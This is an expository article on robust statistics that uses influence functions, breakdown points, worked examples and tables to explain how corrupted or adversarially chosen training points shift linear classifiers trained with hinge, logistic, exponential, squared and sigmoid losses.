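# Breakdown points and influence functions: how far corrupted training data can move a linear classifier

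## What does it mean for a learned rule to resist corrupted data?

Robust statistics studies how estimates behave when part of the data is wrong. Errors can come from a misplaced decimal point, a faulty instrument, mixed-up records, or deliberately planted false entries. *Model Selection in Kernel Based Regression using the Influence Function* (Debruyne, Hubert and Suykens, 2008) calls a method robust, roughly, if its results match what the majority of the observations indicate, wherever the minority lies. Robustness has two standard measures. The influence function is the rate at which an estimate changes when a vanishing fraction of bad data appears at a chosen place. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can make the estimate useless.

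Both measures were first used for simple quantities, such as the centre of a list of measurements. They also apply to rules learned from examples, because a training procedure is an estimator that takes in data and returns a rule.

Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected the available figures on gross errors and concluded that 5 to 10% of wrong values is the rule rather than the exception. A spot check of medical data in one clinic found 8 to 12%. Seismogram readings contained 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected ones, and an experienced industrial statistician considered anything from under 1% to 20% usual.

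### Linear classifiers and the losses that train them

A two-class linear classifier labels each object +1 or −1. It takes a feature vector x, a list of numbers that describe the object, and predicts the sign of w·x + b, where the weight vector w and the intercept b come from training data. This rule divides the feature space with a flat boundary perpendicular to w. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) uses this form to study training sets that an attacker has tampered with.

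For a training point with features x and label y, the margin is y(w·x + b). It is positive when the rule classifies the point correctly, and a large negative margin means a confident mistake. Without an intercept, the margin is w·(y·x), so the features and label matter only through their product y·x, called the signed point. A point at x = 2 with label −1 and a point at x = −2 with label +1 both have the signed point −2, so they have the same effect on training.

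The obvious aim of training is to make few mistakes. The count of mistakes is hard to minimise, however, as Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018), in *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point*, point out, and so practitioners minimise a surrogate loss instead: a smoother function ℓ of the margin that is large for mistakes and small for correct predictions. Training then looks for the w and b that minimise

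(1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + λ‖w‖².

The last term is the optional ridge penalty. It discourages long weight vectors, more strongly for larger λ, and setting λ = 0 removes it. Most popular surrogates are convex, meaning their graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. With a convex loss, if no small change to w and b improves the solution, then no other solution is better.

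The table compares five losses. Support vector machines use hinge loss, logistic regression uses logistic loss, AdaBoost uses exponential loss, and least squares uses squared loss. The fifth, sigmoid loss, is the only bounded one. It never exceeds 1, however wrong the prediction, but it makes training non-convex. In the table, m is the margin, and each loss is applied to a point at margin −10.

| Loss | Formula | Value at m = −10 | Steepness at m = −10 | Steepness as m falls further | Bounded? |
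|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 11 | 1 | stays at 1 | no |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 10.0 | just under 1 | approaches 1 | no |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 22,026 | 22,026 | grows exponentially | no |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 121 | 22 | grows in proportion to 1 − m | no |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^m) | just under 1 | 0.00005 | falls to 0 | yes |

Loss definitions vary slightly between papers. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) uses base-2 logarithms in the logistic loss, which only rescales it, and sets the squared loss to zero beyond margin 1 so that very confident correct predictions are not penalized. Its sigmoid loss is 1 − tanh(km), which for k = 1/2 is exactly twice the formula in the table.

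The steepness columns matter most for robustness, because the slope of the loss at a point determines how strongly that point pulls on the weights. At margin −10, a single point's pull is 22 times as strong under squared loss as under hinge loss, and 22,026 times as strong under exponential loss. The error bounds in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) follow the same order. For rules of size up to B, they worsen roughly linearly in B for hinge and logistic loss, quadratically for squared loss and exponentially for exponential loss.

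### A hundred points to compute with

These differences are easy to follow by hand on a very small data set with one feature and 100 training points, fitted without an intercept. Of these points, 80 have signed point +1 and 20 have signed point −1. The 20 are clean data and represent the ordinary overlap between classes that no linear rule can remove. A positive weight w gets the 80 right and the 20 wrong, and a negative weight does the reverse.

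The total logistic loss is 80 ln(1 + e^(−w)) + 20 ln(1 + e^w). Its derivative is zero where 80/(1 + e^w) = 20e^w/(1 + e^w), so e^w = 4 and w = ln 4 = 1.386, the logarithm of the 80-to-20 odds. The total hinge loss is 100 − 60w for w between −1 and 1, so it falls as w rises to 1. Above 1, the loss on the 80 correct points stays at zero while the loss on the 20 wrong ones keeps growing, so the minimum is at w = 1. The other two convex losses give smaller weights, ln 2 = 0.693 for exponential and 0.6 for squared.

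All four classifiers get 80% of the points right, because in one dimension the prediction depends only on the sign of w. A ridge penalty does not change this. With hinge loss, the weight stays at 1 for λ up to 0.3, then shrinks as 0.3/λ without reaching zero or changing sign.

The total sigmoid loss falls from 50 at w = 0 towards 20 as w grows, without ever reaching it, so no finite weight is best unless a penalty is added. The limit of 20 is the number of mistakes, which shows how closely a bounded loss can approximate the count that training is meant to reduce.

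### Ways to corrupt a training set

Contamination is the part of the training data that does not come from the process of interest. A claim about robustness means little unless we know how the contamination enters the data.

Corruption can add bad points to the good ones or replace good points with bad ones. Adding k bad points to n good ones makes the bad fraction k/(n + k), so adding 25 points to the 100-point example makes 20% of the data bad. Replacing m of n points makes the fraction m/n, so replacing 25 of the 100 makes it 25%. The literature uses both conventions, often without much care. *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points* (Serfling, 2009) showed that the choice hardly matters for breakdown. Replacing k of n points is equivalent to adding k points to the remaining n − k, and if the breakdown point has a large-sample limit under one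 convention, it has the same limit under the other. Serfling says this excuses authors who have compared one estimator's addition breakdown point with another's replacement breakdown point.

Corrupting only the labels limits how far a signed point y·x can move. The features stay fixed, so a wrong label turns y·x into −y·x, which is equally far from the origin but on the opposite side. In the 100-point example, a false label can at most turn a +1 into a −1, whereas a replaced point can be placed at −1,000. According to *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025), most existing work on robust supervised learning concerns label noise, and noise on both inputs and labels is harder to handle.

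Theorists most often use a mixture model, which Peter Huber proposed in 1964. Each observation comes from the distribution of interest P with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution Q with probability ε, so the overall distribution is (1 − ε)P + εQ. The number of bad points is therefore random. With 100 points and ε = 0.05, it averages 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) compares this model with one that replaces a fixed fraction of the points, and finds that fixing the fraction removes the fluctuation from the random count but leaves the contamination terms in its bounds unchanged.

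In the mixture, the corrupted points are chosen at random, which gives some protection. *RobustLDS* (2026) also describes the strong contamination model, which lacks this protection because an adversary looks at the entire data set and then changes up to a fraction ε of the points at will. If 10 of the 100 points are corrupted at random, about 8 of them come from the 80 correct points and 2 from the 20 wrong ones, whereas an adversary would pick all 10 from the correct points.

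Malicious noise falls between these two models. The bad examples are selected at random, but an adversary decides what each one contains. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) proves that a learner that succeeds under malicious noise also succeeds under Huber's mixture with the same ε.

### The influence function

To define the influence function, regard an estimator as a function T that takes a whole distribution of data F and returns a number or a vector. Now put a small fraction ε of the data at a single place x and shrink the rest in proportion. The influence function at x is the resulting change in the estimate per unit of contamination, in the limit of very little contamination:

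IF(x; T, F) = lim (ε → 0) [T((1 − ε)F + ε·δₓ) − T(F)] / ε,

where δₓ denotes a distribution with all its mass at x. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors*, give it in this form. It is a derivative, and Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, introduced it as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator". In a sample of n points, one extra point at x shifts the estimate by roughly IF/n.

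If F has mean μ, the contaminated distribution has mean (1 − ε)μ + εx, which differs from μ by ε(x − μ). Dividing by ε gives the mean's influence function, IF = x − μ. Its magnitude grows without limit as x moves away from μ, so a single distant point can shift the mean by any amount.

The median's influence, by contrast, depends only on which side of the center the bad data lies, not on how far away it is. Suppose the good data has a density f that is symmetric around 0, and a fraction ε of bad data sits at some x to the right. The new median θ has half the total mass below it, so (1 − ε)F(θ) = 1/2, where F(θ) is the share of the good data below θ. For small ε, F(θ) is about 1/2 + ε/2. Near 0, F rises at rate f(0), so θ is about ε/(2f(0)). The influence is therefore 1/(2f(0)) for every x to the right and −1/(2f(0)) for every x to the left. For a standard normal distribution, 1/(2f(0)) is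 about 1.253.

This protection reduces precision somewhat when the data are clean. Debruyne and colleagues compare the large-sample variances of the sample median and the sample mean. For normal data, the median's variance is 1.571 times the mean's. For the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, the sample median's variance is 2.47 and the sample mean's is infinite.

The mean and median are both M-estimators, Huber's name for estimates that minimise a total loss over the data. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances and the median the sum of absolute distances. Marusic and colleagues state the general rule that the influence of a point is proportional to the slope of the loss there. Squared distance keeps getting steeper, so a point's influence on the mean, x − μ, grows without limit, while absolute distance has a constant slope, so the influence on the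 median stays at ±1.253. According to Huber (1964), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, the best compromise is a loss that is quadratic near the centre and linear further out, which gives the estimate with the smallest worst-case variance over mixtures of a normal distribution with a symmetric contaminating one.

A linear classifier trained by minimizing a surrogate loss is also an M-estimator, but its influence function depends on the features as well as the slope of the loss.

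### The breakdown point

The breakdown point allows for any amount of contamination, not just tiny amounts. For an estimator applied to n points, it is the smallest fraction m/n such that replacing m points in the worst possible way can move the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. In *The Breakdown Point*, Davies and Gather (2007) calculate it for the median as (n + 1)/2, rounded down to a whole number, then divided by n.

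Replacing one value can move the mean by any amount, because the mean shifts by the change in that value divided by the sample size n. The mean's breakdown point is therefore 1/n, which is 1% for a sample of 100 and approaches zero as the sample grows.

The median of 100 values is the average of the 50th and 51st smallest. If 49 values move far to the right, the other 51 fill the first 51 places, so the median is still an average of two genuine values. If one more moves, the 51st value is corrupted and the median can move arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point is 50%. No estimator of location that shifts along with the data can do better. Suppose we add a million to 50 of 100 measurements. The new data differ in 50 places from the original data, and also in 50 places from the original data with a million added to every value. An estimator that could withstand any 50 replacements would have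 to be near both the original estimate and that estimate plus a million.

Other estimators have breakdown points in between. A trimmed mean, which discards a fraction α of the values at each end and averages the rest, has breakdown point α.

Hampel shows why this matters in practice with a famous data set from 1905, ten differences in the extra sleep that two drugs produced. Nine lie between 0 and 2.4 hours, and the tenth is 4.6 hours. For decades, textbooks used the data set as an example of a normal distribution. The mean is 1.58 hours and the median 1.30, and without the 4.6 the mean is 1.24. If a clerk had written 46 instead of 4.6, the mean would have been 5.72 and the median still 1.30.

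What counts as a "useless" estimate depends on the quantity being estimated. An estimate of spread fails when it goes to infinity, but also when it collapses to zero, since data that vary then appear constant. Davies and Gather give a sample of 11 numbers, five of them equal to 1.3. Its median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median, breaks down after a single replacement, because a sixth 1.3 makes it zero. In a sample without ties, it breaks down only when almost half the points are bad. So a breakdown point depends on the data as well as the method.

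### Why there are two measures

As Huber remarks, Gauss knew he had chosen the normal distribution and squared errors largely for mathematical convenience. Around 1960 the American statistician John Tukey asked what happens if the normal distribution is only nearly right. When he mixed a normal distribution with 10% of a second one three times as wide, the efficiency of the mean dropped to about 70%. For estimates of spread, fewer than two such observations in a thousand were enough to make the standard deviation worse than the average absolute deviation, which textbooks had dismissed as inefficient.

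Huber's 1964 paper supplied the first general theory of robust estimation. Hampel's 1968 Berkeley thesis added the influence function and the breakdown point. The breakdown point first appeared in print in Hampel's 1971 paper, *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, which defined it as a property of an estimator in the limit of large samples. In 1983, David Donoho and Huber gave a simpler definition based on the number of replaced points, and most later work uses that version.

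Hampel explained much later, in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), why his thesis needed both the influence function and the breakdown point. He describes the influence function as the first term of a Taylor expansion, a straight-line approximation to how the estimate responds to contamination. Such an approximation needs a warning about how far it can go. The simplest warning he could think of was the breakdown point, the distance to the nearest point at which the true response becomes infinite. The idea drew partly on the "tolerance of extreme values" that Joseph Hodges had proposed in 1967. The influence function is thus a local measure, valid near clean data, and the breakdown point is a global one.

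The median of a standard normal population illustrates both the breakdown point and the influence function. The table gives the median's shifts, in standard deviations, when all the bad data lie far to the right.

| Bad fraction | Straight line from the influence function | True shift, chance picks the points to replace | True shift, adversary picks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.063 | 0.066 | 0.126 |
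| 12.5% | 0.157 | 0.180 | 0.319 |
| 25% | 0.313 | 0.431 | 0.674 |
| 40% | 0.501 | 0.967 | 1.282 |
| 49% | 0.614 | 2.062 | 2.326 |
| 50% | 0.627 | infinite | infinite |

When the corrupted points are chosen at random, linear extrapolation is accurate at 5% corruption, 13% too low at 12.5% and 27% too low at 25%. This fits fairly well with Hampel's rule of thumb that, under mild conditions, linear extrapolation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. The values in the last column are about twice the linear extrapolation even at the lowest corruption level, because an adversary gains both by adding a bad point on the right and by removing a good one from the left, while the influence function at x counts only the effect of adding a point at x.

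The 50% breakdown point alone would give a poor picture of this table, because it leaves out the finite shifts an adversary can force by corrupting less than half the data. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) object that the classical definition is by construction very pessimistic, since it considers only unlimited damage. They propose measuring the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can move an estimate by a chosen finite amount. For the median of a large normal sample and a shift of 0.67 standard deviations, that fraction is 25%.

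The textbook definition of breakdown also suits classifiers poorly because it requires the weight vector to become infinite, and the length of that vector doesn't affect which side of the boundary a point falls on. Zhao and colleagues started from this problem. In the 100-point example, weights of 1 and 1,000 make the same 80 correct predictions, while a weight of −0.01, which is very close to the clean fit, gets 80 points wrong.

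## How far does one corrupted point move a linear classifier?

Most surrogate losses give no closed formula for the trained weights, so their influence function takes more work than the mean's. The weights do satisfy an equation, though, and that is enough. At the minimum of the training objective the gradient is zero. One training point contributes the slope of the loss times its signed point, ℓ′(m) y x, and the ridge penalty λ‖w‖² contributes 2λw. Without an intercept, the clean weights therefore satisfy

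E[ℓ′(m) y x] + 2λw = 0,

where E is the average over the clean data. Now place a fraction ε of the data at one corrupted point with features x₀, label y₀ and margin m₀. The condition becomes

(1 − ε) E[ℓ′(m) y x] + ε ℓ′(m₀) y₀x₀ + 2λw = 0,

and w now depends on ε. Differentiate with respect to ε and set ε = 0. The clean average loses a little of its share, which contributes −E[ℓ′(m) y x], and by the first equation that equals 2λw. The corrupted point contributes ℓ′(m₀) y₀x₀. The weights also move, at the rate IF, and this changes the gradient by H·IF, where H is the average curvature of the penalised loss:

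H = E[ℓ″(m) x xᵀ] + 2λI.

Here x xᵀ is the matrix of products of pairs of features and I is the identity matrix. The contributions must sum to zero, so

IF(x₀, y₀) = −H⁻¹ [ℓ′(m₀) y₀x₀ + 2λw].

The same formula covers an intercept, treated as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1 and is not penalized. Steinwart and Christmann (2008), in *Support Vector Machines*, derive the formula with the implicit function theorem, which ensures that the weights vary smoothly with ε as long as H is invertible. A positive λ guarantees that H is invertible. Koh and Liang (2017) do the same kind of calculation for machine-learning models in general, assuming a training objective that is strictly convex and twice differentiable.

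The term 2λw is the same wherever the corrupted point lies. It appears because adding the point reduces the weight on the clean data but leaves the penalty at full strength. The influence depends on the corrupted point only through the product of the slope ℓ′(m₀), the signed point y₀x₀ and the inverse curvature H⁻¹.

The curvature depends only on the clean data and the clean fit, but it affects how far a corrupted point moves the classifier. Suppose one feature, unrelated to the others, has a tenth of their spread. Without a penalty, the curvature in its direction is about a hundredth of theirs, so the same pull moves its weight about a hundred times as far. Because the feature's values are also smaller, predictions on clean points shift about ten times as much.

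### The losses compared on one added point

In the 100-point example, the logistic fit has weight ln 4 and therefore curvature 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the formula gives a signed point s an influence of 6.25s/(1 + 4^s). The influence is 1.25s·2^(−s) for exponential loss and s(1 − 0.6s) for squared loss. Dividing these influences by 100 predicts the effect of adding one point, and refitting with that point gives the true effect. Tukey's sensitivity curve is the true effect multiplied by the sample size.

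| Added signed point | Logistic: predicted | Logistic: refitted | Exponential: predicted | Exponential: refitted | Squared: predicted | Squared: refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.050 | −0.049 | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.016 | −0.016 |
| −10 | −0.63 | −0.54 | −128 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.35 |
| −30 | −1.88 | −1.30 | −403 million | −0.67 | −5.70 | −0.57 |
| +10 | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 | +0.0001 | +0.0001 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

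At −1, where the added point resembles the 20 wrong points already present, the prediction is nearly exact for all three losses. The formula also covers deletion. Debruyne and colleagues treat removing one point as contamination by the negative fraction −1/(n − 1), and use this to approximate leave-one-out errors without refitting n times. Deleting one of the 20 wrong points from the logistic fit should therefore raise the weight by 0.051, and refitting also gives 0.051.

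The slope of the logistic loss approaches −1 for badly misclassified points, so their influence grows in proportion to the size of their features. For correctly classified points, the slope shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, much faster than the features grow. Their influence peaks at a margin of about 1.28, and in this example no such point can raise the weight by more than 0.013.

With the added point at −30, the formula predicts the wrong sign for the logistic weight. It predicts a change of −1.88 from the clean weight of 1.386, which would make the weight negative and misclassify 80 of the 100 original points. The refitted weight is 0.086, which is still positive and classifies those 80 correctly. The formula overshoots because it holds the curvature fixed at its clean value. As the weight falls, the clean points move into the part of the logistic curve that bends most, and their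 total curvature rises from 16 to nearly 25, so the same additional pull from the added point moves the weight less. The weight becomes negative only once the added point lies beyond −60.

Exponential loss is the extreme case. At the clean fit, the point at −10 has a margin of −6.9 and a slope of 1,024 in absolute value, which is why the influence function gives the absurd prediction of −128. But the slope shrinks sharply after even a small drop in the weight. At the refitted weight of 0.15, the point's margin is −1.5 and its slope is about 4.5. The exploding influence function correctly shows that exponential loss is extremely sensitive to the first trace of contamination, but it is useless here for predicting where the weights end up.

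Squared loss also penalises points that are classified correctly by a wide margin, because it increases as the margin grows past 1. A point at +10, which the clean rule classifies correctly, therefore pulls the weight down from 0.6 to 0.35. The same point has no noticeable effect under logistic or exponential loss.

Hinge loss needs separate treatment because it has a kink at margin 1, and in the 100-point example the fitted weight, w = 1, is exactly at that kink. The average loss over the clean points falls at rate 0.6 just to the left of w = 1 and rises at rate 0.2 just to the right. A small enough fraction of new data at any fixed point cannot reverse either slope, so the minimum stays at w = 1 and the influence function is zero everywhere. Refitting with each of the four added points in the table also leaves the weight at 1.

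A zero influence function does not imply perfect robustness, because it depends on the order of the limits. A small enough fraction of corrupted points at any fixed location has no effect on the classifier, but any fixed fraction has a large effect if the points are far enough away. With one added point, the hinge weight jumps from 1 to just below zero once the point passes −60.

The zero influence also depends on the kink in the hinge loss. With λ = 0.6 the hinge weight shrinks to 0.5, and all the clean margins lie on the sloping part of the loss. The general formula then applies again and gives any signed point s below 2 an influence of (s − 0.6)/1.2, which is linear in s. A point at −10 should lower the weight by 0.088, and refitting lowers it by 0.087. When features spread continuously over a large population, the kinks of individual points usually average out into a smooth objective,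 and hinge influence is then generally nonzero too.

### Extreme features and wrong labels

A corrupted point needs a steep loss slope and large features to do much damage. A bad leverage point has both because its features are extreme and its label contradicts the clean rule. A less obvious case arises with two or more features, where a point can lie far from the clean data but almost on the boundary. Its margin is then near 0 and its logistic slope near −1/2, so its influence also grows in proportion to its distance, even though the clean rule barely favors either label.

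Joossens (2006), in *Robust Discriminant Analysis*, studied a robust alternative to logistic regression in which extreme misclassified points have little influence. With one feature, every point's influence on the error rate is bounded, but with two, points near the boundary and far out along it have unbounded influence. The method must therefore also give less weight to observations with extreme feature values.

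Wrong labels can bias the fit even without extreme feature values. Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, simulated logistic regression with two standard normal features and a constant, and contaminated the samples by flipping responses or by replacing a feature value with 10. In some settings, flipping 1% of the responses was enough to bias the ordinary fit, and so was a single extreme feature value in a sample of 50. The results depended heavily on the true coefficients. With one set, flipping up to 5% of the responses left the ordinary fit almost unbiased, and Victoria-Feser reports having no explanation. Some dependence is expected, because the influence formula evaluates both the slope and the curvature at the clean weights, but the formula alone does not explain the pattern across the individual coefficients.

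### Why a bounded kernel bounds the influence

Many classifiers apply a linear rule to transformed features. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the inner product of the transformed feature vectors of x and x′, so training doesn't have to compute those vectors. The transformed vector of x has length √k(x, x). For the linear kernel x·x′, this is the length of x, which has no upper limit. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), it is always 1 because the distance from x to itself is zero, so a recording error that turns a measurement of 4 into 4 million doesn't make the transformed vector any longer.

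Christmann and Steinwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, study when the influence function of such classifiers exists and how large it can be. Their special cases include kernel logistic regression, support vector machines, least squares and the AdaBoost loss. The version of the existence result in Steinwart and Christmann's book requires a convex loss with a continuous second derivative, a positive λ, and a bounded, continuous kernel. If the inputs come from a closed and bounded region, any continuous kernel works, including the linear one.

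The influence formula shows why the bound follows. Let κ be the greatest possible length of a transformed feature vector.

1. Setting w = 0 would cost ℓ(0) per point, so the trained weights cannot cost more. Hence λ‖w‖² ≤ ℓ(0), and the weights are no longer than √(ℓ(0)/λ).
2. Every margin, including that of a corrupted point, therefore lies between −B and B, where B = κ√(ℓ(0)/λ).
3. On that interval a convex loss has some greatest steepness G, so the corrupted point's pull is at most Gκ. The penalty term 2λw is minus the clean points' average pull, so its length is also at most Gκ.
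4. The curvature is at least 2λ in every direction, so dividing by it gives an influence of at most 2Gκ/(2λ) = Gκ/λ.

Steinwart and Christmann prove a bound twice as large, 2Gκ/λ, that does not require the loss to be differentiable and so covers hinge loss. It also applies when the contaminated fraction is not vanishingly small: a fraction ε of arbitrary bad data moves the weight vector by at most 2Gκε/λ. *Quantitative Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines* (2019) gives the corresponding bound for the score at any single input, which is κ times larger and therefore the same for the Gaussian kernel, where κ = 1.

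The choice of loss still matters a great deal. With a Gaussian kernel and λ = 0.01, B = 10 for hinge, squared and exponential loss, because ℓ(0) = 1 for all three. G is the steepness of the loss at margin −10, which is 1 for hinge, 22 for squared and 22,026 for exponential loss. The book's bounds are then 200, 4,400 and about 4.4 million. All three are finite, but only the hinge bound is of much practical interest.

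The hinge bound 2ε/λ is useful only if ε is below √λ, which is 10% for λ = 0.01 and 1% for λ = 0.0001. Otherwise it is no better than the bound 2/√λ, which holds for any data because both weight vectors have length at most 1/√λ. A smaller penalty λ gives less protection, and Steinwart and Christmann compare 1/λ to the tuning constant in Huber's estimator of location, which sets how far out the loss stays quadratic.

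According to a remark in the same book, least squares and AdaBoost have unbounded influence even with a bounded kernel. This conflicts with the theorem, which the margin argument above supports. The remark does hold for regression, where the response can take any value, whereas a class label can only be +1 or −1. Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, show that with a Gaussian kernel the influence in regression is bounded exactly when the slope of the loss is bounded everywhere, which rules out squared loss.

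In their regression experiments, the clean data were 101 points along a line, with inputs from −5 to 5. Adding one, two or three leverage points at input 100 with response 0 had a large effect on the linear-kernel fit, while the Gaussian-kernel predictions stayed stable. However, where there are almost no training data, a single added point can strongly change the Gaussian-kernel prediction nearby, because no other data constrain it. Steinwart and Christmann see the same locality in kernel logistic regression. In their example, a point with the expected label, which has probability 0.982 at that location, has almost no effect on the fit, while a point with the improbable label has an effect that is smooth, bounded and confined to the neighbourhood.

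The bound applies to the influence function for hinge loss whenever that function exists, but the existence theorem excludes losses with kinks, including hinge loss. Christmann and Van Messem (2008) therefore introduced the Bouligand influence function, which uses a type of directional derivative that can handle kinks and equals the ordinary influence function whenever the latter exists. This solves the problem for several regression losses. For classification losses, Van Messem (2011), in *Robustness and Consistency Results for Support Vector Machines*, could not verify the key assumption and left it as an open problem.

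### From a change in weights to a change in errors

None of the refits in the table above reverses the sign of the weight, so none changes a prediction on the original 100 points. With more features, the direction of the weight vector also matters. This effect is easiest to calculate for two Gaussian classes centred at +μ and −μ, with unit variance in every direction.

The signed point of a random example is then Gaussian around μ, whichever class it came from. The rule errs when w·(y·x) is negative. That quantity has mean ‖w‖‖μ‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and μ, and standard deviation ‖w‖. The length of w cancels, which leaves

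error = Φ(−‖μ‖ cos θ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The best rule has θ = 0.

| Angle from the best direction | Error if ‖μ‖ = 1 | Error if ‖μ‖ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 15.9% | 0.13% |
| 10° | 16.2% | 0.16% |
| 30° | 19.3% | 0.47% |
| 60° | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |

A 10-degree tilt barely raises the error rate, and a 30-degree tilt raises it by only 3.4 percentage points when ‖μ‖ = 1. For the better-separated classes, a 30-degree tilt adds fewer percentage points but multiplies the number of errors by about 3.5.

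The error in the table barely changes at first because it has its minimum at θ = 0 and grows with the square of θ nearby. By symmetry, training with any of the convex losses on a large clean sample from these classes yields weights along μ. A small fraction ε of contamination tilts the weights by an angle proportional to ε, so the error rises in proportion to ε². The error's first-order influence function is therefore zero for every possible corrupted point.

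Joossens gives a more general argument that needs no geometry. If the clean rule is already optimal, no contamination can reduce the error, so the influence on the error is never negative. Any influence function also averages to zero over the clean distribution, so this one must be zero almost everywhere. The published version of the work, *Logistic discrimination using robust estimators* by Croux, Haesbroeck and Joossens, uses influence functions for the error rate to compare ordinary and robust logistic regression.

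The comparison needs the second-order influence function, which is the second derivative of the error with respect to ε. For the two classes above, and with an intercept, Joossens's formula reduces to

IF2 = ‖μ‖ g(‖μ‖) · (IF_b² + ‖IF_⊥‖²) / ‖w‖²,

where g is the standard normal density, IF_b is the influence on the intercept, and IF_⊥ is the part of the weight influence perpendicular to μ. A fraction ε of contamination adds about ½ε²·IF2 to the error. The part of the influence along μ has dropped out, since it only changes the length of w.

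Two corrupted points of similar size can have very different effects. In an example with two features, μ = (1, 0), no intercept, logistic loss and 1,000 clean points, the clean weights are (2, 0) and the curvature in the sideways direction is 0.112. A corrupted signed point at (−10, 0) shortens the weight vector without tilting it, so the error stays at 15.9%. One at (−10, 10) tilts the vector by about 2.5 degrees and adds about 0.02 percentage points to the error. With only 100 clean points, the formula would give ten times the tilt and a hundred times the added error, but a single point would then have so much influence that the approximation is doubtful.

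Ordinary sampling error provides a check on the formula, because even clean samples tilt the weights and shift the intercept a little. The expected increase in error is the average of IF2 over the clean distribution, divided by 2n. Joossens simulated logistic regression on 200 training points with three features and ‖μ‖ = 0.5, where the best possible error is 30.85%. The formula adds 0.66 percentage points, giving 31.5%, and the simulated error averaged 31.52% over 1,000 training sets. For ‖μ‖ = 1.5, the formula gives 7.01% and the simulation 7.03%. The second-order term is therefore very accurate when the disturbance is as small as sampling noise.

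A single outlier can disturb a classifier much more when the data set is small. Joossens took 40 observations on whether blood vessels in the skin of the fingers narrow after a breath, with the volume and rate of the breath (both on a log scale) as features. She then added one observation without narrowing at the position (s, s) and increased s. The clean features lie roughly between −1.5 and 1.5, so a point at s = 4 is already a huge outlier, yet it hardly changed the error rate of ordinary logistic regression. As s increased further, the error rate rose, eventually to about 50%. Joossens explains that the error rate rose so late because the added points lie near the line through the centre of the data and perpendicular to the boundary, where influence on the error is smallest.

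### When the clean rule is not the best one

The first-order term vanishes only if the clean rule minimises the error, and minimising a surrogate loss need not produce such a rule. Suppose there is one feature and two equally common Gaussian classes, with class +1 having mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and class −1 having mean −1 and standard deviation 2. Squared loss with an intercept puts the threshold at 0, halfway between the means, and has an error of 23.4%. The best threshold is −0.24, with an error of 23.0%, because the narrower class has the higher density between −0.24 and 0.

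At a threshold of 0, the error has a slope of 0.033, so a small shift in the threshold changes the error by about 0.033 times the shift. A point at x with label y has an influence of x − 3.5y on the threshold. A point labelled −1 at x = +10, mixed in at one part per thousand, raises the threshold by 0.0135 and the error by about 0.04 percentage points. A point labelled +1 at x = −10 is just as badly mislabelled, but it lowers the threshold by the same amount and slightly reduces the error.

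First-order analysis is the right tool for classification rules that are not optimal. Croux and Dehon (2001) used it for robust versions of linear discriminant analysis, which estimates the class means and a shared covariance matrix and derives the boundary from them. Joossens notes that they could omit the second-order term because the rules they studied were not optimal. Influence averages to zero over the clean data, so if a bad point has a first-order effect on the error, it raises the error in some positions and lowers it in others.

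## What counts as breakdown for a classifier, and how few points cause it?

By the textbook definition, an estimate breaks down when bad data can push it to infinity. This definition doesn't suit a linear classifier, because bad data can reverse all its decisions while its weights stay finite, or push its weights to infinity without changing any decision.

### Weights that go to infinity

Scaling up w and b together changes no decision. In logistic regression it only brings the fitted probabilities closer to 0 and 1.

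Suppose we replace the 20 wrong points of the 100-point example, one by one, with points at +1. After 19 replacements, the odds are 99 to 1 and the logistic weight is ln 99 = 4.6. After the twentieth, no point is left on the wrong side, so the loss keeps falling as w grows and no finite weight minimises it. By the textbook definition, logistic regression has broken down at 20% contamination, yet it still classifies the original 80 points at +1 correctly. If we instead replace just one of those 80 points in the original example with a point at −1,000, the refitted weight is −0.0035, which misclassifies all 80. The textbook definition does not count this as breakdown, because the weight has moved by only 1.39.

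The count of 20 is an example of a general result. Christmann (1994), in *Least Median of Weighted Squares in Logistic Regression with Large Strata*, studied how many points one must replace before the estimate goes to infinity. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression Model*, report that the answer is the number of observations in overlap. This is the smallest number whose removal lets some linear rule separate the rest, with points on the boundary allowed. It depends only on the sample and is the same for every sensible estimator, robust or not, so it can't be used to choose between training methods. Christmann concluded that, under a weak condition, no estimator for binary data has a high breakdown point in this sense. The exception is data with large strata, meaning many observations with the same feature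 values, where a modified estimator reaches about 50%.

Croux and colleagues proved that if the clean classes overlap, then for any fixed number of added points, the coefficients of the ordinary logistic fit stay within a bound that holds wherever those points lie. Künsch, Stefanski and Carroll, who proposed in 1989 to look at added points instead of replaced ones, had claimed that extreme additions could send the coefficients to infinity.

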